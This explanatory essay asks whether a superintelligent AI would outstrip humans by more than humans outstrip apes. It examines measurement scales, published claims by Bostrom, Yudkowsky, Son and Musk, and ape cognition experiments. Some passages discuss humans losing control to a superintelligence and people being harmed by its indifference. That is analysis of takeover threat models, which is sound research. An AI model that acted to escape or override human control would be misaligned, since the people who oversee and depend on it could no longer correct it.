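# Would superintelligent AI be further above humans than humans are above apes?

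## What the two gaps are and what it would mean to compare them

Superintelligence usually means an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No publicly available system fully fits that description, so people trying to convey what one would be like most often say it would be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, or further. Some public figures say it would be very much further above us. In this comparison, the human–ape gap is the difference in cognitive ability between humans and the other great apes, with chimpanzees as the usual example. The AI–human gap is the corresponding difference between a superintelligence and humans.

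The size of the AI–human gap matters because it could affect whether people can challenge what an AI does. When a government licenses logging in a forest where chimpanzees live, the chimpanzees cannot object. They don't know the licence exists, and no explanation would help them understand it. If the AI–human gap is that large or larger, people might be unable to follow what an AI was doing, let alone contest it. If it is much smaller, more like the gap between a surgeon and a patient, people might still be able to ask for reasons, get a second opinion and refuse what the AI proposes.

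### Three ways to be superintelligent

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are worse than one brain at many tasks. For example, you cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

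In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which are summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on that chapter. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform anything that exists now, including today's companies. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The notes compare the three forms to ways of being a better baker, who might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes.

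A large lead in one of these need not mean a lead in another. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person would get through about four working years in an eight-hour day, but it would still get stuck wherever the person would. Extra copies help little unless a job can be split into parts. The reading-group notes give the example of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would find it only a bit sooner than one. According to the notes, it is not obvious how to multiply quality by ten.

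Speed is hard to use in the ape comparison, because whatever separates people from chimpanzees is mostly not speed. Few people would expect a chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster to discover Pythagoras's theorem. So a claim that some AI thinks a million times faster than a human could be true and still give no number to compare with the human–ape gap. Bostrom defines the quality form by the animal comparison itself, as intelligence at least as far above ours in quality as ours is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Under that definition, the AI–human gap is at least as large as the human–ape gap by stipulation. The broader definition, greatly outperforming the best humans at nearly everything, leaves the question open.

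Real systems already have uneven leads. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported, in *AI software progress*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities and led on mathematics benchmarks, but did not lead on software engineering. But the companion site to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, because groups of humans have repeatedly used fairly small leads in science, technology and planning to great effect. This argument is about power, which is only one of the things people mean by a gap.

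### Four meanings of "gap"

In the plainest sense, each gap is a difference in **tasks achieved**. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, while people do that and also build telescopes and run pension funds. The size of the gap depends heavily on which tasks are counted. A careful child can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child. At long multiplication, a pocket calculator far outperforms any human. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, adds the AI researcher François Chollet's objection that good performance on familiar tasks need not reflect how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar ones, since training can stand in for the ability to generalise.

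The list also doesn't specify who is competing. An adult alone in a forest without tools or schooling achieves much less than the same adult would with a library and eight billion potential trading partners. Some of the apparent gap between human and ape brains is therefore cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that grows as each generation builds on what it learned from the last. The comparison with AI has the same ambiguity, because the AI's opponent might be an unaided person, a person equipped with other AI systems, or all of humanity working together. The gap could be enormous in the first case and modest in the last.

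A gap can also lie in **what a mind can understand at all**. Most people could not discover a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but they can follow one in about ten minutes once somebody shows it to them. A chimpanzee cannot follow it with any teacher or any amount of time. People can often follow ideas they could not have discovered, and oversight depends mainly on following. An AI might discover things far beyond what humans could discover, but which a patient human with good notes could still follow. Or some of its ideas might be permanently beyond human understanding. In between are ideas that a person could grasp in principle but only after three hundred years. For anyone who has to decide within days whether to approve a plan, those ideas are as inaccessible as ones humans could never understand.

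We could also compare **the design or size of the brain or machine**. Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, has the best-known picture of this kind. He draws a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein bunched towards the left and a long empty stretch to their right. Yudkowsky explains that the village idiot and Einstein are almost touching because he is measuring the distance between brain designs, and both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. When he showed the diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that it looked wrong and that Einstein belonged far to the right.

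They may not have been disagreeing about any fact. If the line stands for brain anatomy, Yudkowsky's spacing is reasonable. If it stands for contributions to physics, the village idiot and the chimpanzee are both at zero and Einstein is far above them, as Hofstadter wanted. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research project AI Impacts, reports this mismatch. On tasks that people care about, the range of human performance looks large compared with the space below it, even though human brains are extremely similar. Distance in design also doesn't show which mind is more capable. A pocket calculator differs more from a human brain in design than a chimpanzee's brain does, but nobody concludes that the calculator is further above us. An AI could be built very differently from a human brain and be only slightly better at thinking, or be built similarly and be much better.

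Finally, one could compare **power over the world**. Brock quotes a 2015 radio interview in which Bostrom said that humans have power over other animals because of their intelligence, that machines more intelligent than humans could likewise be very powerful relative to us, and that the fate of gorillas now depends on what humans do. Brock objects that the gorilla example illustrates helplessness without establishing which capacities would produce it. Anyone making the argument has to explain what the machine can do and how that would give it power over people who may resist.

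The objection is fair, but it shows only that claims about power need their own argument, not that the power gap would be small. Human power over other apes has grown immensely in the last ten thousand years while human brains have changed little, so the difference between one human brain and one chimpanzee brain can't fully explain the size of that gap today. Numbers, weapons and organisation also matter. Similarly, an AI with a modest lead in ability might end up with much more power than humans if it had many copies and access to the right machinery, while a brilliant system with no access to anything might have no power at all.

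### What kind of scale the comparison needs

Even if we define the gaps in terms of tasks, we still need to put apes, humans and machines on a single scale to say which gap is larger. No such scale has been agreed on, but we can say what kind would work.

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how much information their numbers carry. Three of his types matter here.

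An ordinal scale gives only order. In a race, for example, the winner may finish a hundredth of a second or ten minutes ahead of the runner-up, and their positions are the same.

An interval scale has equal steps as well as order. On the Celsius scale, for example, the rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as big as the rise from 20 to 30. But zero on the Celsius scale is a convention, so something at 60 °C is not twice as hot as something at 30 °C, an example given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, and 140 is not twice 86.

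A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, which means none of the quantity is present. Weight is measured on a ratio scale, so ten kilograms is twice as heavy as five kilograms, and the ratio stays the same if you convert both to pounds.

"Twice as smart" therefore requires a ratio scale, with a real zero of intelligence. So does "orders of magnitude smarter", since Stevens allows logarithms only on ratio scales. Comparing two gaps requires less than a ratio scale but more than an ordinal one. In an invented example, a chimpanzee scores 10 on a test, a human 100 and a superintelligence 500. The human–ape gap is 90 points and the AI–human gap is 400, which looks over four times as large. But if the test gives only an ordinal scale, any relabelling that keeps the order is equally legitimate. Taking the base-ten logarithm of each score is one such relabelling, and it gives 1, 2 and roughly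 2.7. The human–ape gap is now 1 and the AI–human gap roughly 0.7, so the human–ape gap is the larger one, although the three minds are the same.

On an interval scale, relabelling the scores can't change which of two gaps is larger. The only relabellings allowed multiply every score by the same positive number *a* and add the same number *b*, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. For any two scores *y* and *z*, the gap after relabelling is (*az* + *b*) − (*ay* + *b*), which is *a*(*z* − *y*). Every gap is multiplied by *a*, so the larger gap stays larger. Someone can therefore hold that "twice as smart" is meaningless and still consistently believe that the AI–human gap exceeds the human–ape gap.

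Even on a perfect ratio scale, which gap is larger can depend on whether we subtract or divide. If 10, 100 and 500 were kilograms, the second gap would be larger by subtraction (400 against 90) but smaller by division (a factor of five against a factor of ten). People who say that an AI will be "further above" us seldom say which they mean.

IQ is the obvious candidate for a scale of intelligence, but it isn't a ratio scale, although it began as a ratio. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* says that the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a child's mental age by the child's actual age. A five-year-old who performed like a typical ten-year-old would have scored 200. Modern tests instead report where a person falls in the population, with the average set at 100. The psychologist Haier (2014) explains in *Increased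 intelligence is a myth (so far)* that a person with an IQ of 130 is in the top 2%, but this doesn't make them 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100.

It is unclear whether IQ even has equal steps. Haier calls it an interval scale, yet he also writes that the scores only estimate a rank order and that going from 100 to 103 is not the same as going from 133 to 136. Stevens wrote that intelligence is "usefully assessed on ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales". In 1959 he listed standard scores, the family to which IQ belongs, among the interval scales, but with a question mark, according to the note *S. S. Stevens Revisited*. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's classification of scales as a guide for designing statistical software. Their objection concerns which methods analysts may apply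 to their data, and IQ would still lack the zero needed to call one person "twice as smart" as another.

### Units

Arguments about the gap often use three units. One is the order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude is a factor of a thousand.

A standard deviation (SD) measures spread within a population, and on most IQ tests one SD is 15 points. SDs work well within the range of human ability. If ability follows the usual bell curve, about eight people alive today should be at least six SDs above average. Only about one person in 800 billion should reach seven SDs, and 800 billion is about a hundred times the number of people alive. Saying that an AI is twenty SDs above the human average therefore extends the curve far past anyone who could be used to calibrate it.

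Effective compute is how much training computation older algorithms would have needed to get the same result. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives it as the efficiency gain multiplied by the training compute. If a new algorithm needs a third of the computation and a lab also uses ten times as much computation, effective compute rises thirtyfold, or about one and a half orders of magnitude.

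Effective compute has a true zero, so we can say that one system had a thousand times more of it than another. But it is an input, and a thousand times the input need not produce a thousand times the ability. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* offers a guess that each extra order of magnitude adds around 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within a human profession. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would add 3.6 SDs, which is a large gain but not a thousandfold increase in ability.

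### Where evidence could come from

Researchers can give apes and humans the same problems, compare their brains, and look at how long our ancestors took to get from the abilities of apes to those of humans. No full superintelligence is available to test, so evidence about it has to be indirect. Some comes from how much AI systems have improved with more computing power, and some from calculations of the physical limits on machines. Games, forecasting and persuasion provide evidence about the performance ceiling, which is the best result possible at a task, however intelligent the performer. AI's results on open problems in mathematics and science are the nearest thing to direct observation. There is also a philosophical argument, which needs no measurements, that there is no level of understanding above the human one. If it is right, the AI–human gap could be vast in speed and in tasks achieved,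 but there would be no gap in what can be understood at all.

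## Published claims about the size of the gap

Published claims about the size of the gap between superintelligent AI and humans consist of drawings and analogies, inferences from the speed of computer hardware, multiples given in speeches and interviews, and one definition from a forecasting model. None of them is based on a measurement of the gap, and the most extreme numbers tend to come with the least reasoning.

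### Pictures

In 2008, Yudkowsky published a line of minds running from the mouse to Einstein and beyond. Its implications for superintelligence depend on the long stretch to the right of Einstein, which he filled with examples from science fiction. In the essay on Read the Sequences, he placed a "Jupiter Brain" there, a computer the size of a planet, along with Deep Thought, the computer in Douglas Adams's novels that deduces the existence of rice pudding and income tax before anyone has connected its data banks. He admitted that relying on fiction was "the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence", but thought that reading science fiction helped people imagine minds far beyond Einstein's.

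Some of the essay's arguments don't depend on novels. One is that a chimpanzee couldn't tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much difference either. This argument is weak, because being unable to tell two things apart doesn't make them similar. Someone who reads no Japanese, for example, can't tell a poem from an invoice in that language.

A better argument is that the brain is poorly suited to science. Humans evolved to hunt and to argue over how to share the meat, and a brain with trillions of synapses needs its full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers. Yudkowsky also calculates that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for sixteen hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. No scientist comes close to that. So there is probably a lot of room above human ability in physics and mathematics, although we can't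 tell from this argument how much. The amount of room may also differ between fields. Yudkowsky guesses that arguing for a larger share of the meat required more intelligence than hunting, in which case humans should be harder to beat at persuasion than at physics.

Tim Urban's widely read blog post *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015) compares levels of intelligence to steps on a staircase, with animals and humans on the lower steps. Urban wrote that a machine two steps above us would be only slightly superintelligent, but its lead over us would be as vast as the human–ape gap. A machine near the top would be as far above us as we are above ants. He thought that a real superintelligence might soon be far above the whole staircase, perhaps "a million times higher".

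Urban made clear that he meant the quality of intelligence, not its speed. He wrote that a chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper but can't grasp that anybody built it. He concluded that we likewise could never understand what a machine two steps above us was doing, even if it tried to explain.

That conclusion needs two assumptions. The first is that the steps are equal in size, which requires the staircase to be at least an interval scale, but Urban drew it without measuring anything. The second is that equal steps have equal effects. This could fail if there is a threshold somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, such as being able to follow a long explanation in words. A mind that crosses it gains an enormous amount, and another step of the same size might not cross anything comparable. The physicist David Deutsch holds that there is no further threshold of this kind above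 humans. Urban may be right that there is one, but the staircase doesn't establish it.

Both pictures also assume that every intelligent being has at least a rough place on a single scale from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model of intelligence. The paper proposes instead that AI may be strange, so that even the most capable systems sometimes fail at tasks that look obvious. A strange superintelligence could be far better than us at most things and worse at a few, so it would have no single place on the scale.

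### Inferences from hardware

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that a superintelligent AI might surpass us in intelligence as much as an average person surpasses a beetle or a worm, rather than as much as a scientific genius surpasses an average person. He based this on the advantages available to machines, several of which rest on measured properties of hardware and brains. For example, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while processors of the time ran at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. A computer can also be as large as a warehouse, while a brain has to fit in a skull.

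These facts are good evidence that a machine could be fast and big. They don't by themselves show that it would be as far above us as we are above beetles, because speed isn't what separates us from beetles. Bostrom himself was wary of putting a number on such a machine's intelligence. He wrote that if we learned a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could actually do, since it might just be very good at IQ tests.

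Yudkowsky and Soares use similar facts in the first chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to argue that any practical ceiling on intelligence is far above humans. Part of their argument is about speed. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while fast neurons fire about a hundred times, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if a machine needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural firing, it could still think human-quality thoughts ten thousand times faster than humans do.

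The allowance of a thousand operations is an acknowledged guess, and an allowance of a million would give a factor of ten. The result is also only a lower bound on the lead in speed. People would have great trouble supervising a mind that did ten thousand years of human-quality thinking in a year, but clock speeds have no bearing on whether it would have thoughts that we couldn't follow.

### Masayoshi Son's multiples

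Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has estimated several times since 2017 how intelligent superintelligence would be, but both his figure and what he compares it with keep changing.

At a telecoms conference in Barcelona in February 2017, Son predicted that within thirty years a computer would have an IQ 1,000 times that of the average human (Pressman 2017, *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says*). Taken literally, this is an IQ of 100,000, or 6,660 standard deviations above average, but the IQ scale has no true zero, so one score can't meaningfully be a multiple of another.

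In October 2023, Son said that by 2030 AI would be ten times as intelligent as all of humanity combined, according to Fortune's *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish* (2023). At a meeting of SoftBank's shareholders in June 2024, he spoke of AIs 10,000 times smarter than the most intelligent person on the planet, according to Fortune (2024). Quartz instead reported a forecast of AI 10,000 times smarter than humans within a decade.

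These figures are hard to reconcile. If intelligence adds up across people, ten times all of humanity is about 80 billion times one average person, and 10,000 times the cleverest person would be a large retreat from that unless the cleverest person equalled about eight million average people. If intelligence doesn't add up this way, it isn't clear what ten times all of humanity means. Son probably didn't base either figure on a calculation.

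In December 2025 Son repeated the figure of 10,000 in a meeting with the South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung. RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* reports him saying that the human brain differs from a goldfish's by 10,000 times, and that "we will become fish" while AI becomes like humans. He reassured Lee that a superintelligence wouldn't need to eat people, since it doesn't eat protein. In 2023 he had compared people who resisted AI to goldfish.

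Son didn't say what differs by 10,000 times between humans and goldfish, but the number of neurons is the most likely candidate, and it can be roughly checked. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a goldfish would need about 8.6 million. A common estimate for the adult zebrafish, a smaller relative of the goldfish, is around ten million brain cells, which would make the human-to-zebrafish ratio about 8,600. The goldfish has a bigger brain and probably more neurons, perhaps several times more, so the human-to-goldfish ratio is likely to be in the low thousands. As a rough count of neurons, Son's figure is about the right size but probably too high.

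Chimpanzees are usually estimated to have about 28 billion neurons, and humans have only about three times as many. If an AI exceeded us by a factor of 10,000 on the same measure, its ratio to us would be more than 3,000 times as large as our ratio to chimpanzees. The contrast is much smaller in orders of magnitude, four compared with about half of one, but the AI–human gap is still about eight times as large. Son is therefore claiming that, in hardware, the AI–human gap will be much larger than the human–ape gap.

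Son's ratio compares neuron counts and tells us much less about ability. People have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and that difference accompanies everything that separates the two species, including language and mathematics. Extra neurons may be so valuable that 10,000 times as many would produce something we can't imagine, or most of the difference may come from brain wiring and cumulative culture, which a neuron count doesn't measure. Son's ratio is equally consistent with both explanations. There is no test on which people score 10,000 times as high as goldfish, and Son didn't propose one.

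### Elon Musk's chimpanzees

In 2026, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, compared the gap between superintelligent AI and humans with the gap between humans and apes at least twice. In an earlier television interview, described in Axios' *Elon Musk*, he said only that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin".

In July Elon Musk told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten. He said it was hard to imagine that chimpanzees would be in charge of a vastly more intelligent species. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of the interview, he says that the AI–human gap will be "vastly greater than the difference in intelligence between AI and chimpanzees". That would put AI closer to chimpanzees than to humans, so he presumably meant that the gap will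 be vastly greater than the one between humans and chimpanzees. He gave no measure of the gap and no evidence for the claim.

Musk returned to the subject in an interview with his biographer, Walter Isaacson, recorded in August and broadcast in October. Two Chinese versions differ on what he compared. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), Musk said that if the total of digital intelligence reached a million times the total of biological intelligence, it would be hard to imagine humans staying in control. In 虎嗅网's edited translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he speaks of a system with a thousand or even a million times the cognitive ability of humans.

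The first version could come true without any machine being smarter than a person. There are about eight billion people, so eight quadrillion machines of ordinary human ability would bring the total to a million times ours. Humans might well lose control in that world, but it would be because the machines outnumbered them. Only the second version compares one mind with another, and its figure of a million has no unit.

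Musk made another claim about totals on the Moonshots podcast, where he agreed with the host, Peter Diamandis, that humans would become what Diamandis called a "microscopic minority" of the intelligence in the solar system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026) quotes the exchange. Musk also used the figure of a million there, saying that an AI using a million times as much electricity as all of civilisation would still need only about a millionth of the Sun's output. (The true share is nearer a hundred-millionth, which helps his point.) This claim is about how much energy is available and leaves open how much ability that energy would produce.

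Musk also told Isaacson that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling us, just as people don't bother to govern the chimpanzees in a forest. But people still log those forests, so a superintelligence's indifference could harm us too.

### Who gains from a large gap

Son and Musk both have a financial interest in the answer, because investors will pay more for a share in a product they believe will be 10,000 times smarter than any person. SoftBank is a major backer of OpenAI, and Son told the 2024 shareholders' meeting that he thought he "was born to realize ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Musk's companies build AI models and humanoid robots, and he plans to run data centres in space. He also told Isaacson that AI and robots would be needed to fix the American deficit (Allen, 2026, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit*). The Economist's *Elon Musk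 gives future-gazing vision for humanity* remarks that his decision to be optimistic about AI "conveniently serves his own interests".

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and a larger gap also strengthens their case. These incentives don't show that any of them is insincere or wrong, and Yudkowsky was drawing his line long before there was an AI industry to oppose. But people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it both benefit if the gap sounds enormous, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

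### A definition in standard deviations

The most exact published statement is in *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional. The definition doesn't mention apes.

The group spells out the arithmetic for a related milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher. Take the researchers at a leading AI company and imagine drawing endlessly more people from whatever process produced them, as if from parallel Earths. Find the percentile that the AI would occupy in this endless population, and convert the percentile to SDs above the median using the normal bell curve. Writing *s* for the result, the AI qualifies when

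*s*(AI) − *s*(best researcher) = 2 × [*s*(best researcher) − *s*(median researcher)].

Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers. The best would be about 3.1 SDs above the median, so the AI would have to be 6.2 SDs above the best, or 9.3 above the median. Only about one researcher in a hundred billion billion would be that good, which is why the definition needs parallel Earths. Redwood Research guesses that each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 1.2 SDs. At that rate, getting from the best researcher to this level would take about five orders of magnitude.

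The bar is higher for a larger group, because the best member of a larger group is further from its median. For superintelligence in general, the AI Futures Project therefore specifies the group as everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, and defines the median professional as the person who would be in the middle if they had all trained for the job. In a pool of two million people, the best would be about 4.9 SDs above the median and the bar would be at 14.7 SDs.

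This is a threshold for using a word, and an AI could go far past it. The model around it is mostly about dates. One of the forecasters put a 60% chance on superintelligence arriving within three years of AI taking over all of a leading company's coding. The group says that only some of the model's inputs come from data, the rest are intuitive guesses, and the model calculates the milestones for general ability very roughly. The model also has a built-in limit to intelligence, at which progress eventually levels off, so it can't be used as evidence about where the limit is.

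On Yudkowsky's line, an AI could meet the AI Futures Project's definition and still be much closer to us than we are to chimpanzees. If the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is tiny compared with the human–ape gap, so is the distance from a median professional to the best one, and doubling it still gives a small distance. With Hofstadter's spacing, which puts Einstein far to the right, the same AI would be a long way above us. So two people could agree that an AI had just become superintelligent, and agree on its lead in SDs, but disagree about whether that lead was comparable to ours over chimpanzees. The blogger Scott Alexander has also challenged Yudkowsky's picture, using evidence from games.

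## Experiments that compare humans with apes

Psychologists have tested the usual assumption that the human–ape gap is enormous by giving humans and chimpanzees the same problems. The size of the gap depends heavily on the problem. Small children and chimpanzees score about the same on some tasks, and chimpanzees do better on a few. The children do far better on tasks that involve learning from someone else.

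### The same tests for toddlers and apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average and lived in African sanctuaries, and the orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia. The researchers chose children of that age because the children had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze.

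These are the average shares of correct answers, with some of the individual tasks:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Tracking a reward when containers change places | 57% | 70% | 47% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
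| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to ask for a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children's margin over the apes differed between the two kinds of task, whereas greater general intelligence alone should have given them a similar lead on both. Herrmann and colleagues therefore concluded that skills for communicating with other people and learning from them set humans apart from apes early in life. Children then use those skills to acquire most other human abilities.

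The averages are only rough measures of ability. On many tasks a participant could get a third or a half of the answers right by guessing, while on other tasks guessing didn't help, so 74% against 36% doesn't mean the children were twice as good at dealing with others. A few trials also affect the averages a lot. Each participant tried the stick task only once, and without it the children would have led the chimpanzees by 80% to 63% on tasks about cause and effect. The copying task had only three trials but accounts for about two-thirds of the children's lead on social tasks. With a different but equally reasonable set of tasks, the children might have led on both kinds, or by much less on the social ones.

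De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, objected that the conditions favoured the children, who had a parent with them and heard spoken instructions from a member of their own species, while the apes were alone, confined and tested by a human. In a reply printed alongside, Herrmann's team said that most of these differences also applied to the physical tasks, on which the children did no better than the apes. The team had also measured how participants reacted to unfamiliar people and objects, and found that the children were shyer than the apes.

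This is a good answer to the suggestion that the testers created the whole gap on social tasks. It gives less support to the tie on physical tasks, because if the conditions generally helped the children, the apes might have won on equal terms. In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens and colleagues found the same problem in a list of studies that reported human superiority. In all of them, the apes worked from inside cages and the humans didn't, and the two groups also differed in age and preparation.

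Captivity could bias the results in either direction. Kalan and Tennie (2026), in *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, warn against treating the performance of traumatised or deprived apes as the upper limit of what apes can do. But they write that contact with humans typically seems to improve apes' social learning and cognition.

A more serious problem for measuring the human–ape gap is that other animals do about as well as apes on these tests. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that macaques and baboons got results largely comparable to those of apes, and *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports the same of ravens. Either all these animals are closer in ability than most people suppose, or the tests are too coarse to show the differences. The tests are certainly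 too easy for adult humans, who would presumably get almost everything right.

### Memory for numerals

A chimpanzee has beaten adult humans on one memory task. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007, *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*) taught chimpanzees at Kyoto University to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the hardest test, five numerals appeared in random places for 210 milliseconds, too briefly for participants to look around the screen, and then white squares covered them. Participants had to touch the squares in numerical order. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu got about 79% of the trials right, and none of the nine university students scored close to that. The students did worse when the numerals appeared more briefly, while Ayumu did about equally well at every duration.

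But Ayumu had practised the task for many sessions, and the students hadn't practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. Two people is a small sample, but enough to show that the task isn't beyond adult humans. Ayumu was also the best of the six chimpanzees, and his mother, Ai, did worse than the average student.

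Taking in a scene at a glance is only part of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) concludes from a review of experiments that chimpanzees can hold about two items, roughly as many as a child of four or five, while adult humans can hold about seven. Chimpanzees did better in a 2019 experiment that required them to remember which boxes they had already searched. The best of them remembered at least four, according to The Conversation's *Chimpanzees’ working memory is remarkably similar to our own*. SEED Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* reports that one of the researchers compared the chimpanzees' performance to that of seven-year-old children. The figure of seven for adult humans is also on the high side because it includes the benefit of memory tricks, and some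 psychologists put the underlying capacity at four. So humans might be able to hold three or four times as many items in working memory as chimpanzees, or the difference might be much smaller.

### Building on what others know

Copying produced the widest gap in Herrmann and colleagues' results, and it matters because cumulative culture depends on passing knowledge on. *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (Dean, Kendal and colleagues, 2012) used a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the solution to the last. Sliding a door released a piece of carrot. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released some apple, and turning a dial released a grape. Children got stickers instead, which became more attractive at each stage. The participants worked in groups so that a solution could spread.

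After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more the second. No capuchin monkey reached the third stage in 53 hours. Fifteen of 35 children aged three and four reached it in two and a half hours. In another experiment, chimpanzees who could watch a trained companion work through all three stages did little better.

The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 occasions on which a child told another what to do, and 215 on which a child gave away a sticker. They saw no chimpanzee or monkey do either. All 15 children who reached the third stage had received instruction or stickers from others, or had mostly copied what they saw. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had none of this support.

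The primatologist Victoria Horner told Yong (2012), in *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, that chimpanzees are naturally competitive over food. The chimpanzees might have been more tolerant if they had been working for stickers, and the children might have been less easy-going over sweets. *Young children fail to generate an additive ratchet effect* objects that Dean and colleagues didn't test any children alone. A bright four-year-old might be able to open the whole box without help, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence about cumulative culture than it seems. Also, all the teaching was in words, so the experiment compared apes with children who already had language, one of the most useful products of human culture.

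A more recent experiment shows that chimpanzees can learn things from each other that they fail to invent. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a kind of vending machine in the enclosures of two groups in Zambia, with 66 chimpanzees in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open against a spring, put the ball in and let the drawer close. In three months none of them managed it. The researchers then trained one female from each group, and within two months of their return 14 others had learned how to do it. Rachel learned after seeing it done only nine times, while Maggie saw it done 289 times and never learned.

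The researchers lost their recordings of hundreds of failed attempts from the first three months in a theft at the university. They also couldn't tell whether the learners had copied the actions or had just noticed which objects mattered. The solution spread, but nobody improved on it.

Improving on a method seems to be harder for chimpanzees than for humans. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees learned a laborious way of getting a token out of a box and then saw a quicker one. Few switched until the researchers made the old way much less efficient. *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children* (Davis, Rawlings and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with American children aged three to five, most of whom switched. The primatologist Christophe Boesch argued from more than thirty years of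 fieldwork that some techniques of wild chimpanzees, such as getting honey out of underground nests, built up over generations. But *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that this history is inferred, since nobody has observed it happening.

A small difference in how well individuals pass on techniques can produce a large difference in how many their groups have. Suppose each generation of a group invents one new technique and passes on half of the techniques it already has. The group will never have more than two. If it passes on 99% instead, the number climbs towards 100. Individuals in the second group are only about twice as good at passing on techniques, and no better at inventing them, but their group ends up with fifty times as many.

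### The individual gap and the accumulated gap

There are therefore two human–ape gaps. The individual gap is between one human and one ape, each using only what they can work out alone. The accumulated gap is between a human with inherited knowledge and an ape without it.

The accumulated gap is much larger. An educated adult can predict an eclipse or treat an infection. No chimpanzee can do these things, but neither could a human who had learned nothing from other people. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Nobody could ethically test that, and no experiment has cleanly measured the individual gap, since even the toddlers had a year's experience with language. The toddlers matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks, which suggests that the individual gap is modest at age two and a half. It probably widens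 as the brain matures, but ordinary children are also being taught during those years.

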